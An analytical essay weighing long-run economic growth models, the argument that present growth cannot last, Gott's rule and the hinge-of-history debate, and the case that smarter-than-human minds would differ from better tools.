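Economic growth could also have followed several curves instead of one smooth acceleration. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Robin Hanson (1998) fitted a few growth modes to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC, measured by how many people that output could have kept alive. A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy keeps roughly one doubling time.

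| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson also considers the growth of animal brains as a predecessor to hunting. Maximum brain size doubled about every 34 million years. Growth under hunting was roughly 150 times faster, though he grants that brain size and economic output aren't directly comparable.

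Hanson's date for industry looks odd because of how he defines the transition. In his model, a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, and he counts it as dominant once it outgrows the rest. Industry grew up alongside farming and depended on it, so that transition was long and gradual. His best candidate for the fast-growing part is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. Such a sector can be almost invisible until late. A sector that starts at a thousandth of the economy and doubles every year while the rest stands still makes up only about 3% of the total after five years, but half after ten.

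Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three.

Hanson then asked what would happen if there were another transition like the earlier ones. By the rough figures people usually quote, the world economy doubled about every fifteen years when he wrote, and the earlier transitions sped up growth about a hundredfold. Another speed-up of that size would cut the doubling time to about 55 days, and the economy would grow about a hundredfold in a year. Hanson's own figures give an even shorter doubling time, between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, people first notice the new mode in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

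These figures depend heavily on how Hanson joined the modes together. In another version he added up four exponentials, and the fit was almost as good, with an average error of 1.8%. In that version, industry has a doubling time of fifteen years, and an extra mode between farming and industry, which he found hard to interpret, has a doubling time of 58 years. The last two speed-ups are then only fifteenfold and fourfold. Depending on which past speed-up the next one resembles, the next doubling time could be about eighteen days or four years. Both would be extraordinary, but adapting to an economy that doubles in four years would be very different from adapting to one that doubles in eighteen days.

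Since Hanson published his preferred version, the world economy has grown more slowly than it predicted. It put the halfway point of the transition from farming to industry in 2020, when the economy should have been growing at about 5.5% a year, the average of the farming and industrial rates. World output actually grew 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, taking nineteen years to double. Hanson had warned that his timing was less reliable than his growth rates, after refitting the model to data up to 1900 put the transition forty years later. So the shortfall may mean only that industry is taking over more slowly. However, the two-week figure is based on a doubling time of 6.3 years, which has not yet been observed in the world economy.

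The transitions to farming and industry show that such jumps are possible, although many people assume that growth of a few percent a year is a law of nature. They are much weaker evidence of how often jumps come. By Hanson's counts, hunting, farming and industry together have lasted for roughly 27 doublings of world output, with two jumps among them. If a jump is equally likely during any doubling, the best estimate is one chance in thirteen or fourteen per doubling. With a doubling every twenty years, that makes about a 30% chance of a jump within a century. With only two events to go on, the usual 95% range for that figure runs from about 4% to 74%. Including brain growth would add a third transition, but in a different quantity from world output.

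### Roodman's model with chance built in

Roodman worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He returned to the single curve, but with an addition that earlier models lacked. A plague or a lucky invention changes the economy in its own century and also changes the base from which every later century grows. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, borrowed mathematics that finance specialists use to price options, because share prices carry their shocks forward in the same way. His model is roughly

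growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B* + *δ* + chance,

where *Y* is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The constant *δ* mostly stands for decay, as when tools wear out and people forget skills. *B* corresponds to Sandberg's exponent φ minus 1, so apart from the shocks, growth is exponential if *B* is zero and can reach infinity if *B* is greater.

Roodman uses a toy economy to explain why *B* might exceed zero. It starts with one unit each of labour, machines, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. People invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling the workers, machines and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. If people keep investing the same share, each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output becomes 6 × 6 = 36. One more round takes each input to 42 and output to 1,764. Output therefore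 grows by a larger factor each round, first 4, then 9, then 49.

Standard growth theory rules out explosive growth by assumption. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow assumed that technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing else in his model affects, and the model produced steady growth. He later objected to models that explode, joking that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Roodman replies that the standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume it. This is a fair point about the theory, but the assumption could still be close to the truth.

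Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts output at $1.6 billion (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion. In the best fit, *B* is 0.55, so the growth rate doubles every time output grows about 3.5-fold. Roodman then simulated thousands of alternative histories from the same starting point. In one of the first twenty, the economy explodes by 3000 BCE, and in some others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. Real history stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these runs.

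When Roodman started the runs from 2019 instead, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of sixteen years either way. The probability that it never comes was about one in 10⁶⁹. He had hoped that adding randomness would make the infinity merely possible, but in these runs it was still almost certain. The probability is that low only if the formula is right, and he knows the chance that the formula is wrong is vastly greater.

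He also tested where the model fails by fitting it, for each date, to earlier data only and checking where the real figure fell among the simulated ones. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. A run of high results followed by a run of low ones suggests that growth jumped with the Industrial Revolution and then settled down, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

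The predicted date also changes with the data used. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median predicted year for the explosion was 2031. With data up to 2019, it was 2047. Fitting the same model to population alone gives 2175.

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. Like Sandberg, he expects something outside the model, possibly natural resources, to change the trajectory first. In a related simulation, economic activity used up natural resources while sunlight slowly replenished them. The economy still took off, about a thousand years sooner than before, but then resources ran out and output crashed to zero. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look, so output "might someday spike or plunge". This claim is more modest than the one people usually cite him for. It supports the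 expectation of a very large event, but that event could just as well be a collapse.

### How good the ancient figures are

All of these curves rely on estimates for times when almost no one kept counts. A widely used historical database gives its population estimates an uncertainty of ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for the year 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BCE. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas both Kremer and Roodman used, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The sources also aren't independent, since each author tends to copy or adjust earlier ones.

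Output is even harder to estimate. Angus Maddison, the economist whose work underlies most of these series, estimated income per head for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. For earlier dates and those in between, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death grew richer.

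The oldest population figures are the least reliable. Hanson replaced three old estimates of prehistoric population with two newer ones, and his figure for the doubling time of the hunting mode rests largely on those two. One of them was half a million people at about 750,000 BC. Roodman went back to its source, a 1984 article by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, multiplied the population density it gives by the inhabited area, and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the article contained a mistake.

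Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, focused his 2020 criticism on the poor data. He argued that the early figures can't show whether growth accelerated steadily for ten thousand years or jumped a few times, with long flat or uneven stretches in between. When he fitted a curve to the population estimates up to 1700, the exponent that Roodman calls *B* came out between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He also thought farming and industrial societies grew for different reasons. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading crops and breeding animals, and organised research played almost no part.

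The physicist Victor Yakovenko reports something similar in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years. Growth then sped up gradually until about 1700, when it began to follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. This gives Garfinkel some support, since most of the evidence for a hyperbola comes from the last few centuries. But the gradual speed-up before 1700 fits poorly with a clean jump.

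Defenders of steady acceleration have a good arithmetical reply. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years. Hardly any historian would accept more than a small fraction of that, so growth must have been slower earlier on. However, the result depends heavily on the figure for the year 1, and an error well within the stated uncertainty could change the conclusion. If the economy only doubled between then and 1500, the same rate over the earlier period gives about a hundredfold growth, which is not far from the usual estimates.

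Roodman tested his result by shifting all the figures by their full uncertainty. The median date moved only to 2050 when he shifted them down and to 2043 when he shifted them up, so it depends little on the general level of the old estimates. The test doesn't answer Garfinkel's objection, because it moves every figure in the same direction. For a jump to look like a smooth rise, the errors would have to run in different directions, for example with the figure for 5000 BCE too high and the one for the year 1 too low, and nobody can rule that out.

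*A note on historical economic growth*, from Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, argues that even if Garfinkel is right about the jumps, the forecast would hardly change, because Hanson's separate modes also point to a dramatic acceleration this century. The post concedes that the case would be somewhat weaker. Roodman adds that if each mode is much faster than the last and new modes keep coming, a singularity still follows, as it did from Panov's shrinking phases.

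This reply is right that separate jumps don't support expecting 3% growth forever. But it works only if the jumps form a series. You can extend a smooth curve, but two jumps with different causes needn't lead to a third. On Garfinkel's view, we can learn less from the record than either model implies. A growth explosion this century is then possible, but the historical data give no particular reason to expect it by any date.

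### More than a century of steady growth

The most recent data are the best, and they give the least support for extending the curve. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year on average since 1820, with no sustained acceleration since about 1900. Other rich countries have grown faster for a time, as Japan did after the Second World War, but they slowed once they caught up. Growth in world output sped up for longer, reaching about 5% a year around 1960, partly because poorer countries were catching up, and then slowed.

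Tom Davidson, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy, studied the model closely for his own report on explosive growth, defined as gross world product growing by about 30% a year or more. He was fairly sympathetic to the model at first but became much less so, partly because of its forecast for 2020. Even with data up to 2019, it gives a median growth rate of 7% for that year, about twice the average of the previous two decades. (The pandemic made actual growth far lower, but no growth model could have predicted that.) The model bases growth on the size of the economy and doesn't separately account for how fast the economy has grown recently.

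The model's starting growth rate of 7% is a larger error than it looks. Getting there from 2%, the recent rate in the richest countries, takes 1.8 doublings of the growth rate. Another 1.8 doublings lead to about 24%, which is close to explosive growth. The model therefore starts about halfway to explosive growth, and it skips the slower half, because each doubling of the growth rate takes less time than the one before. Davidson made rough corrections to see how much this matters. In the original model, the median year in which growth first reaches 30% is 2043. Forcing growth in 2020 to be 3.5% moved that date to about 2075, and forcing it to be 2% moved it to 2110 or later. Davidson doesn't claim that the corrected models are better, because the last few decades may have been unusually slow. Still, the forecast isn't very useful if one reasonable adjustment can move the date by almost seventy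 years.

The recent slowdown in growth would probably remain even if the statistics were corrected for new inventions. The statistics may miss some growth, because economists struggle to put a value on things that didn't exist before, such as smartphones. But the same was true of railways and electric light, so a correction would raise past growth rates as well.

Roodman's better answer is that growth has slowed before, and each slowdown ended in a burst of innovation, such as the one in Europe during the Enlightenment. A pause of a hundred years is short on a curve that covers twelve thousand years. He also finds the steadiness of growth hard to explain. Population growth is the natural explanation, since more people means more researchers, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per head kept rising at about the same pace.

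Davidson thinks economists can explain the steady growth since 1900 reasonably well. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, steady progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers. Rich countries kept adding researchers even as population growth slowed, because a rising share of people went to university and into research. These models account for the acceleration before 1900, when more output still led to more people, and for the steady growth afterwards, when it no longer did. They also imply that growth will slow once the number of researchers stops rising.

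On this account, Roodman's curve describes how powerful Kremer's loop was while it worked, and the loop began to break down in the richest countries around 1880. Davidson still thinks the curve is a useful sign that growth could accelerate dramatically if the loop were restored. But he doesn't trust it to predict when, because it assumes that the loop never broke down.

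## Whether present growth can last, and whether we live at a special time

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *This Can't Go On* (2021) that the economy can't keep growing at a few percent a year for as long as people tend to imagine. He relies on compound growth and a count of atoms, not on a theory of why economies grow.

### Eight thousand years at 2%

Karnofsky starts from growth of 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. An economy growing at that rate doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it has grown by a factor of

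1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰,

a 3 followed by seventy zeros. The highest estimate he found for the mass of the Milky Way is 4.5 × 10¹² times the mass of the Sun, or about 9 × 10⁴² kilograms. Hydrogen atoms are the lightest, at 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms each, so he treats the whole galaxy as hydrogen to get the largest possible count, about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹ atoms. For each atom in the galaxy, the economy would then have to produce about six times what the whole world produces today. Nobody could fetch atoms from other galaxies in time, because even light needs more than 8,200 years to leave this one.

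The count of atoms hardly matters, since even if it were a thousand times too low, the limit would come only about 350 years later. The growth rate matters more. At 1% a year, the limit is about 16,000 years away. Hanson made much the same argument in 2009, and Karnofsky cites a version for energy in which the limit comes sooner. If energy use grows by 2.3% a year, it rises tenfold each century. Within 1,400 years it would equal the entire output of the Sun, and 1,100 years later the output of all hundred billion stars in the galaxy.

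Karnofsky names three ways the present growth rate could end. Growth could slow and stop (stagnation), it could speed up enormously (explosion), or a catastrophe could permanently ruin the economy (collapse). In an explosion, the economy would just reach the limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year would reach it within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it within twenty years. Either economy would then have to slow down or shrink.

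Whichever happens, the steady growth we think of as normal is very unusual. Growth of a few percent a year began about two centuries ago and, unless long periods of decline interrupt it, can last at most another 82 centuries. Our species has existed for about two thousand centuries, so this period is brief by comparison.

However, the calculation shows only that this period must end within about eight thousand years. Another century of growth at 2% would multiply output by seven, which is fewer than three doublings, and the limit is more than 230 doublings away. Karnofsky compares the world to a plane that is accelerating down a runway and running out of room, but his own figures leave room for about eight thousand years of growth at 2%, and growth in the richest countries hasn't accelerated for more than a century.

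Growth doesn't have to end dramatically, either. Suppose it is 2% today and the rate halves every two hundred years. The economy then levels off at about 300 times its present size, far below any physical limit. Someone born at the start of this decline would see growth fall from 2% to 1.5% by the age of eighty. This counts as stagnation, but no generation would experience it as a break in history. Karnofsky thinks stagnation is less likely than an explosion, but he bases this on Roodman's extrapolation, so his forecast has the same weaknesses. The philosopher William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, points to evidence that growth in the leading economies is already slowing, and to forecasts that falling birth rates will slow it further or make it negative.

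### Whether value could grow without matter

Some readers told Karnofsky that atoms are the wrong thing to count. Economic output measures what people pay for, and a better film or medicine may need no more material than the one it replaces. MacAskill mentions that the American economy grew by about 50% over twenty years without using more energy. If people can keep finding better uses for the same matter, the number of atoms may not limit growth.

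Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, grants that such an economy is conceivable and works out how good life would have to become. If the best second of your life were worth, implausibly, as much as everything the world produces in a year, a whole year of such seconds would be worth about 30 million times that output. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a year like that, growth of 2% a year would reach their combined value in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better.

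This makes ten thousand more years of 2% growth very hard to believe in, provided that 2% growth means people have 2% more of whatever they value. Karnofsky states that assumption openly, but it is the weak point of his reply. Statisticians measure growth by comparing nearby years, so nobody has to judge whether life at the end of a long series is 10⁷⁰ times as good as at the beginning. Comparisons across long periods are doubtful anyway. As MacAskill notes, someone who wanted dodo meat above all else would consider some people in the past far richer than anyone alive. Measured growth might therefore continue after it had stopped being a good measure of how much life improves. That would not support the expectation that life itself will keep improving at the present pace.

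Karnofsky doesn't claim to prove any of this. He asks why anyone would expect a two-century-old trend to last another hundred centuries. That is a fair question, but the trend could end in a gradual slowdown just as well as in an explosion.

### Gott's rule

Karnofsky concludes that we live at an unusual time, whereas other writers start by assuming that we probably don't. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this assumption into a forecasting rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and Gott proposed that we shouldn't expect to be at a special point in time either.

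If you observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls in the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the start of that middle stretch, 1/40 of its life has passed and 39/40 remains, so its future is 39 times as long as its past. At the end, the proportions are reversed. You can therefore be 95% confident that its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. More generally, the chance that something lasts for at least another *Y* times its present age is 1 / (1 + *Y*), so it has an even chance of at least doubling its age.

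The first range below is Gott's own, and the other figures come from the same formula.

| | Age in years | 95% range for the years remaining | Chance of ending within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 0.05% |
| Farming | 11,000 | 280 to 430,000 | 0.9% |
| Growth of a few percent a year | 200 | 5 to 7,800 | 33% |

Under Gott's rule, the older something is, the longer it can be expected to last, so the great length of history makes a large ending soon less likely, not more. If our species were twice as old, its end in the coming century would be about half as likely under the rule. Modern growth looks fragile in the table only because it is young, and the rule doesn't distinguish between an explosion and a slow decline.

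Gott tested the rule on subjects as different as plays and world leaders. On the day his earlier paper on the rule appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports that 40 had since closed, all within the predicted limits. Of the 313 world leaders in power that day, the rule had been right about 295 and wrong about 17, with one case undecided. Gott wouldn't use the rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin.

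The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that these successes don't show what Gott wants them to show. If you know that something is under way but not how old it is, you may well be at any point in its life. Once you learn its age, you should ask how long such things usually last. For example, the rule gives a fifteen-year-old dog an even chance of reaching thirty, although the record lifespan Gott cites is 29.4 years. Gott answers that the rule works for a random dog, or for all the dogs in a sample, but not for the oldest ones, which are special by definition. He is right, but he concedes Caves's main point, since a forecast for humanity concerns one case whose age we know.

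Caves concludes that people should use the rule only when they can't identify a natural time scale. Gott may be justified in applying it to our species, because nobody has records of how long other intelligent species survive. There is better evidence about economic growth, including birth rates and the recent record of the richest countries, so the 33% in the table shouldn't carry much weight.

### The hinge of history

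The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", because people would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors. MacAskill doubts this. He calls a time influential if people can do a lot of expected good by spending a given amount of resources then, rather than investing them for later. He reads Parfit as claiming that we are among the most influential people ever, out of an astronomical number who will live.

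Either of two views, if correct, would mean that we live at a special time. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that humanity had gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom not to, and would be much safer if it survived this period. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect a superintelligence, or whoever controls it, to fix the values that will govern the rest of the future.

MacAskill's first objection concerns the prior, the probability you should give a claim before seeing the evidence for it. He thinks you should treat yourself as a random person among all who will ever live. If humans settle a thousandth of the galaxy's stars, a trillion trillion people may be still to come. Your chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row.

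He also finds the conclusion suspicious. Reasoning that puts us at the most important moment in history should be doubted, just as we would doubt that a pack of cards had been shuffled if it was dealt in perfect order. People in other periods have thought the same about their own time. In the third century BCE, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states, saying that this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

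MacAskill's second objection is that our knowledge is still growing, so our successors will probably be better placed to do good than we are. Well-educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and they knew nothing about most of the dangers to humanity. They would have done more good by leaving their money to us than by spending it.

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes a vast future, whereas Parfit called this the "most dangerous and decisive period" because the future might be short. If a short future is possible, your chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is an average over all the possible futures, and the short ones contribute most of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, your chance is 1 in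 7,700, so your overall chance is at least a tenth of that, or 1 in 77,000, which is about thirteen trillion times MacAskill's figure. MacAskill's low prior still holds if he is asking about a hinge and a vast future together, but then he is no longer testing what Parfit meant.

Mogensen also finds a gap in the second objection. MacAskill compares what people at different times could achieve by spending, but someone deciding whether to save needs to compare spending with investing. If the good people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, the trend gives no reason to wait.

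The philosopher Toby Ord thinks earlier centuries should get a larger share of the probability instead of an equal one, because extinction or a permanent lock-in of values can happen only once, so an early event rules out later ones. He argued this in the comments on MacAskill's blog post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier version of MacAskill's case. Ord used a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: if something could have happened in each of *n* periods but never has, the chance that it happens in the next is 1 / (*n* + 2). For 2,000 centuries of humanity, that gives about 1 in 2,000, the same as Gott's rule. Ord would count lives instead of years, which raises his figure to about 1 in 20, since roughly a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now.

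MacAskill answered that, by this rule, the first human should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person who would ever live. Ord said he would use the rule only where population is very uncertain or one occurrence prevents later ones. This restriction deals with the example, but not with MacAskill's further objection that the answer changes with the starting date. Counting from the Industrial Revolution gives a far higher figure than counting from the first humans.

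Karnofsky has to overcome the low prior himself, because *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021) argues that this century could be the most important ever for humanity. His simpler reply, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, is that if humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among the very first people, whether or not we are influential. About a hundred billion people have lived so far, which would be the first ten-trillionth of a trillion trillion. Most of the improbability in MacAskill's figure therefore comes from how early we are, which is already part of his scenario. Karnofsky supposes a 10% chance that humanity will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next hundred centuries. Spread evenly, that gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000 of being the decisive one.

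### How strong the evidence has to be

MacAskill's 2019 post gives an example with a prior of 1 in 100,000. One of 100,000 centuries is the hinge, and people in that century have what look like strong arguments that they live at the hinge. In one of every hundred other centuries, people have arguments that look just as strong, as they might have had at the birth of a great religion or during a world war. Such arguments are therefore right in one century and wrong in about a thousand, so someone who encounters them should put the chance that they live at the hinge at about 1 in 1,000.

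The evidence here is a hundred times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor. A medical trial that just reaches the usual threshold of significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and some statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". Here is what a factor of 100 does to each of the priors, along with the factor that would raise each to 10%:

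| Prior | Who suggests it | After evidence with a factor of 100 | Factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million trillion | MacAskill, for a vast future | 1 in ten thousand trillion | 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill's 2019 post | 1 in 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky | 9% | 111 |
| 1 in 20 | Ord, in a comment on the 2019 post | 84% | 2 |

The same evidence leaves one person almost sure the claim is false and another fairly confident it is true. They disagree mostly because they start from different priors, and partly because they are asking different questions. Ord's figure is for a decisive event happening this century, while MacAskill's first figure is for our being among the most influential people who will ever live.

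Strong evidence can establish a claim even when its prior is very low. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, but looking at the cards is enough to establish it, because people rarely mistake another order for that one. Arguments about the far future are much weaker evidence, because people often find wrong ones convincing. MacAskill's own estimate in 2019 was between 0.1% and 1%, though he said the range felt made-up and unstable.

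### The most important century and a very large change

Only one century can be the most important ever, so the average century's chance of being that one falls as the future gets longer. If civilisation lasts another billion years, the chance is one in ten million. But any number of centuries can contain a very large change, and the chance of another Industrial Revolution in the next hundred years doesn't depend on what happens a million years from now. Based on the two jumps in Hanson's record, that chance is roughly 30%, with a very wide margin of error. A mill owner in 1800 who predicted that steam power would transform the world would have been right, even if some later century turns out to matter more.

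MacAskill measures how much influence a person could have at a given time, not how large the events of that time are. In the 2019 post, he allows that the twentieth century may have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth, but that a single person could have had more influence in the seventeenth because far fewer people were alive. A Singularity that nobody could foresee or steer would be enormous but not influential by his definition.

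In *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, Karnofsky separates two meanings of the phrase. In the first, humans as we know them stop being the main force in world events. In the second, this century determines the values of a civilisation that fills the galaxy for billions of years. If AI automates scientific research this century, he gives the first at least an even chance and the second at least a one-in-four chance. He adds that his general picture would still be right even if something more remarkable happened five billion years from now.

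The low prior counts most against the second meaning, and against any account in which the Singularity settles the whole future. It counts much less against Vinge's claim, because he compared the Singularity with a past event, the rise of human life. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the prior probability that a given century brings the largest change since our species appeared is about 1 in 2,000. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise that to about 5%, and a factor of 2,000 would raise it to about 50%.

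## Why smarter minds are held to differ from better tools

Vinge based his comparison with the rise of human life on an argument about where inventions come from, not on a growth curve. As Yudkowsky wrote on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, intelligence "has always been the source of technology". Human intelligence has stayed roughly the same for tens of thousands of years, so the same kind of mind designed the first bow and the first jet engine. A technology that produced better minds would change the source of every other technology.

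A better telescope helps astronomers and a better plough helps farmers, but a better mind could improve telescopes, ploughs and anything else that people design. Electricity also spread through most of the economy, but people had to work out how to use it in each factory and kitchen, whereas a technology that could think would work that out itself.

Inventing technology requires intelligence, but it also requires materials, money, earlier discoveries and luck. How much a better mind could achieve depends on which of these is in short supply.

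### The last invention

The most quoted version of the argument comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make". Vinge also quotes Good's condition, which many people leave out, that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

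Much of this follows from the definition, since a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual task will also surpass them at design. The definition doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine, how much better its designs would be, or whether repeated redesign would lead to runaway improvement.

Good had described a way to reach it three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He inferred that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a baby would cost many times more, but engineers could then reach "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage extra. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and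 ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good expected science to then advance far faster than it ever had, and guessed that this would happen in 1978.

He also thought that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the best hope was to breed people of exceptional genius. The argument applies to anything that produces better minds, and Vinge also lists computer networks, closer links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain as alternatives to AI.

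### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge compared the Singularity with human origins because he saw each as a large increase in how fast new designs can be tested. Natural selection tries out variations on real animals, and most of the failures die. The bears that moved into the Arctic needed thousands of generations to evolve their coats, but a cold person can imagine a coat, realise that it needs sleeves, and sew it within a week. Vinge thought this ability to test ideas in the head lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would, in his view, be as big a departure from human history as people were from other animals.

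Vinge distinguished faster thinking from better thinking. A mind like ours that ran a million times faster would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. He called this "weak superhumanity", and he expected something much stranger from minds that were better, not just faster. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. A fast human-like mind might give us the next few centuries of science early, at least where science needs only thought, but a better mind might have ideas that people would never reach.

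Vinge also denied that a machine smarter than humans would be their tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. This claim depends on the machine having purposes of its own, which even a very capable machine can lack. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without having any.

### Whether anyone could see past it

Forecasts for 2100 normally assume that people will still make the inventions and decisions. Vinge concluded that such forecasts would fail once smarter minds took over. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something they couldn't imagine. Good also expected society to change "in an unimaginable way", according to a quotation on organism.earth.

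The computer scientist Nick Szabo objects that the future has always been hard to predict. Nobody can reliably predict share prices, and few people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read.

A defender of Vinge can answer that people in the 1440s at least knew what kind of mind would make the future. But some prediction may be possible even across a large gap between minds. In an email discussion of Vinge's idea, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) compared people to butterflies. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, which is the right response to a person with a net. Finney thought we might predict equally simple things about minds far beyond our own.

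Vinge's claims in that discussion were more modest than his image of a wall. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible within years if progress continued, and that later progress would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson, who had organised the discussion, complained that this seemed to mean only that big changes would come when we get superhumans.

The fact that an event is unpredictable is poor evidence that it will be large. A coin toss is unpredictable, and it usually changes nothing. Someone who could say nothing about the world after the Singularity couldn't say that it would be very different, so we have to know something about what better minds do to expect a large change.

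### People and chimpanzees

The main evidence about better minds comes from comparing humans with other apes. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees roughly six million years ago. The two brains still have the same main parts, though ours is three or four times as large. There are now over eight billion people, some of whom have walked on the Moon, and at most about 300,000 wild chimpanzees, whose survival depends largely on what people decide to do with the forests they live in. If a modest change in the brain had effects that large, another might too.

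In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses human evolution to argue against the idea that each gain in intelligence is far harder to achieve than the last. Evolution had no foresight, yet it produced humans from an ape-like ancestor without making the brain a hundred times larger. He also sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before.

Yudkowsky bases one argument on the human brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less energy. If extra thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better ways of thinking made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper electric light can lead people to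 spend more on lighting.

The inference is sound but limited, because natural selection favors traits that increase the number of surviving offspring, whether or not they lead to inventions. Larger brains may have been an advantage because they helped people outwit rivals or learn from their elders. Yudkowsky also grants that the record contains almost no numbers. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, so further growth in brain size seems to have stopped being an advantage at some point.

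The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, extends the comparison to other animals. A house mouse has 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. The cat has almost eleven times as many as the mouse but doesn't seem eleven times cleverer, so extra neurons probably bring diminishing returns, but this didn't prevent humans from taking over most of the planet.

### The case for culture

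The claim that human intelligence has hardly changed also helps the critics. If it is true, a rise in intelligence can't explain why people have achieved so much more in the last ten thousand years than in the hundred thousand before. Hanson made a similar point to Finney in 1998, arguing that growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, though brains ran no faster. The number of people and the stock of knowledge they passed on did change.

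Researchers on cultural evolution think this stock of accumulated knowledge explains most of what humans have achieved. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, a population of people with fairly weak individual intelligence can, over generations, produce things far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent. Even the paper clip and the dinner fork went through a series of worse versions. People also learned to make bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide, edible by soaking it at length and toasting it. A clever cook who skipped a step would notice nothing wrong, because the remaining cyanide can be too faint to taste and still harm people over the years, so following tradition was safer than thinking for oneself.

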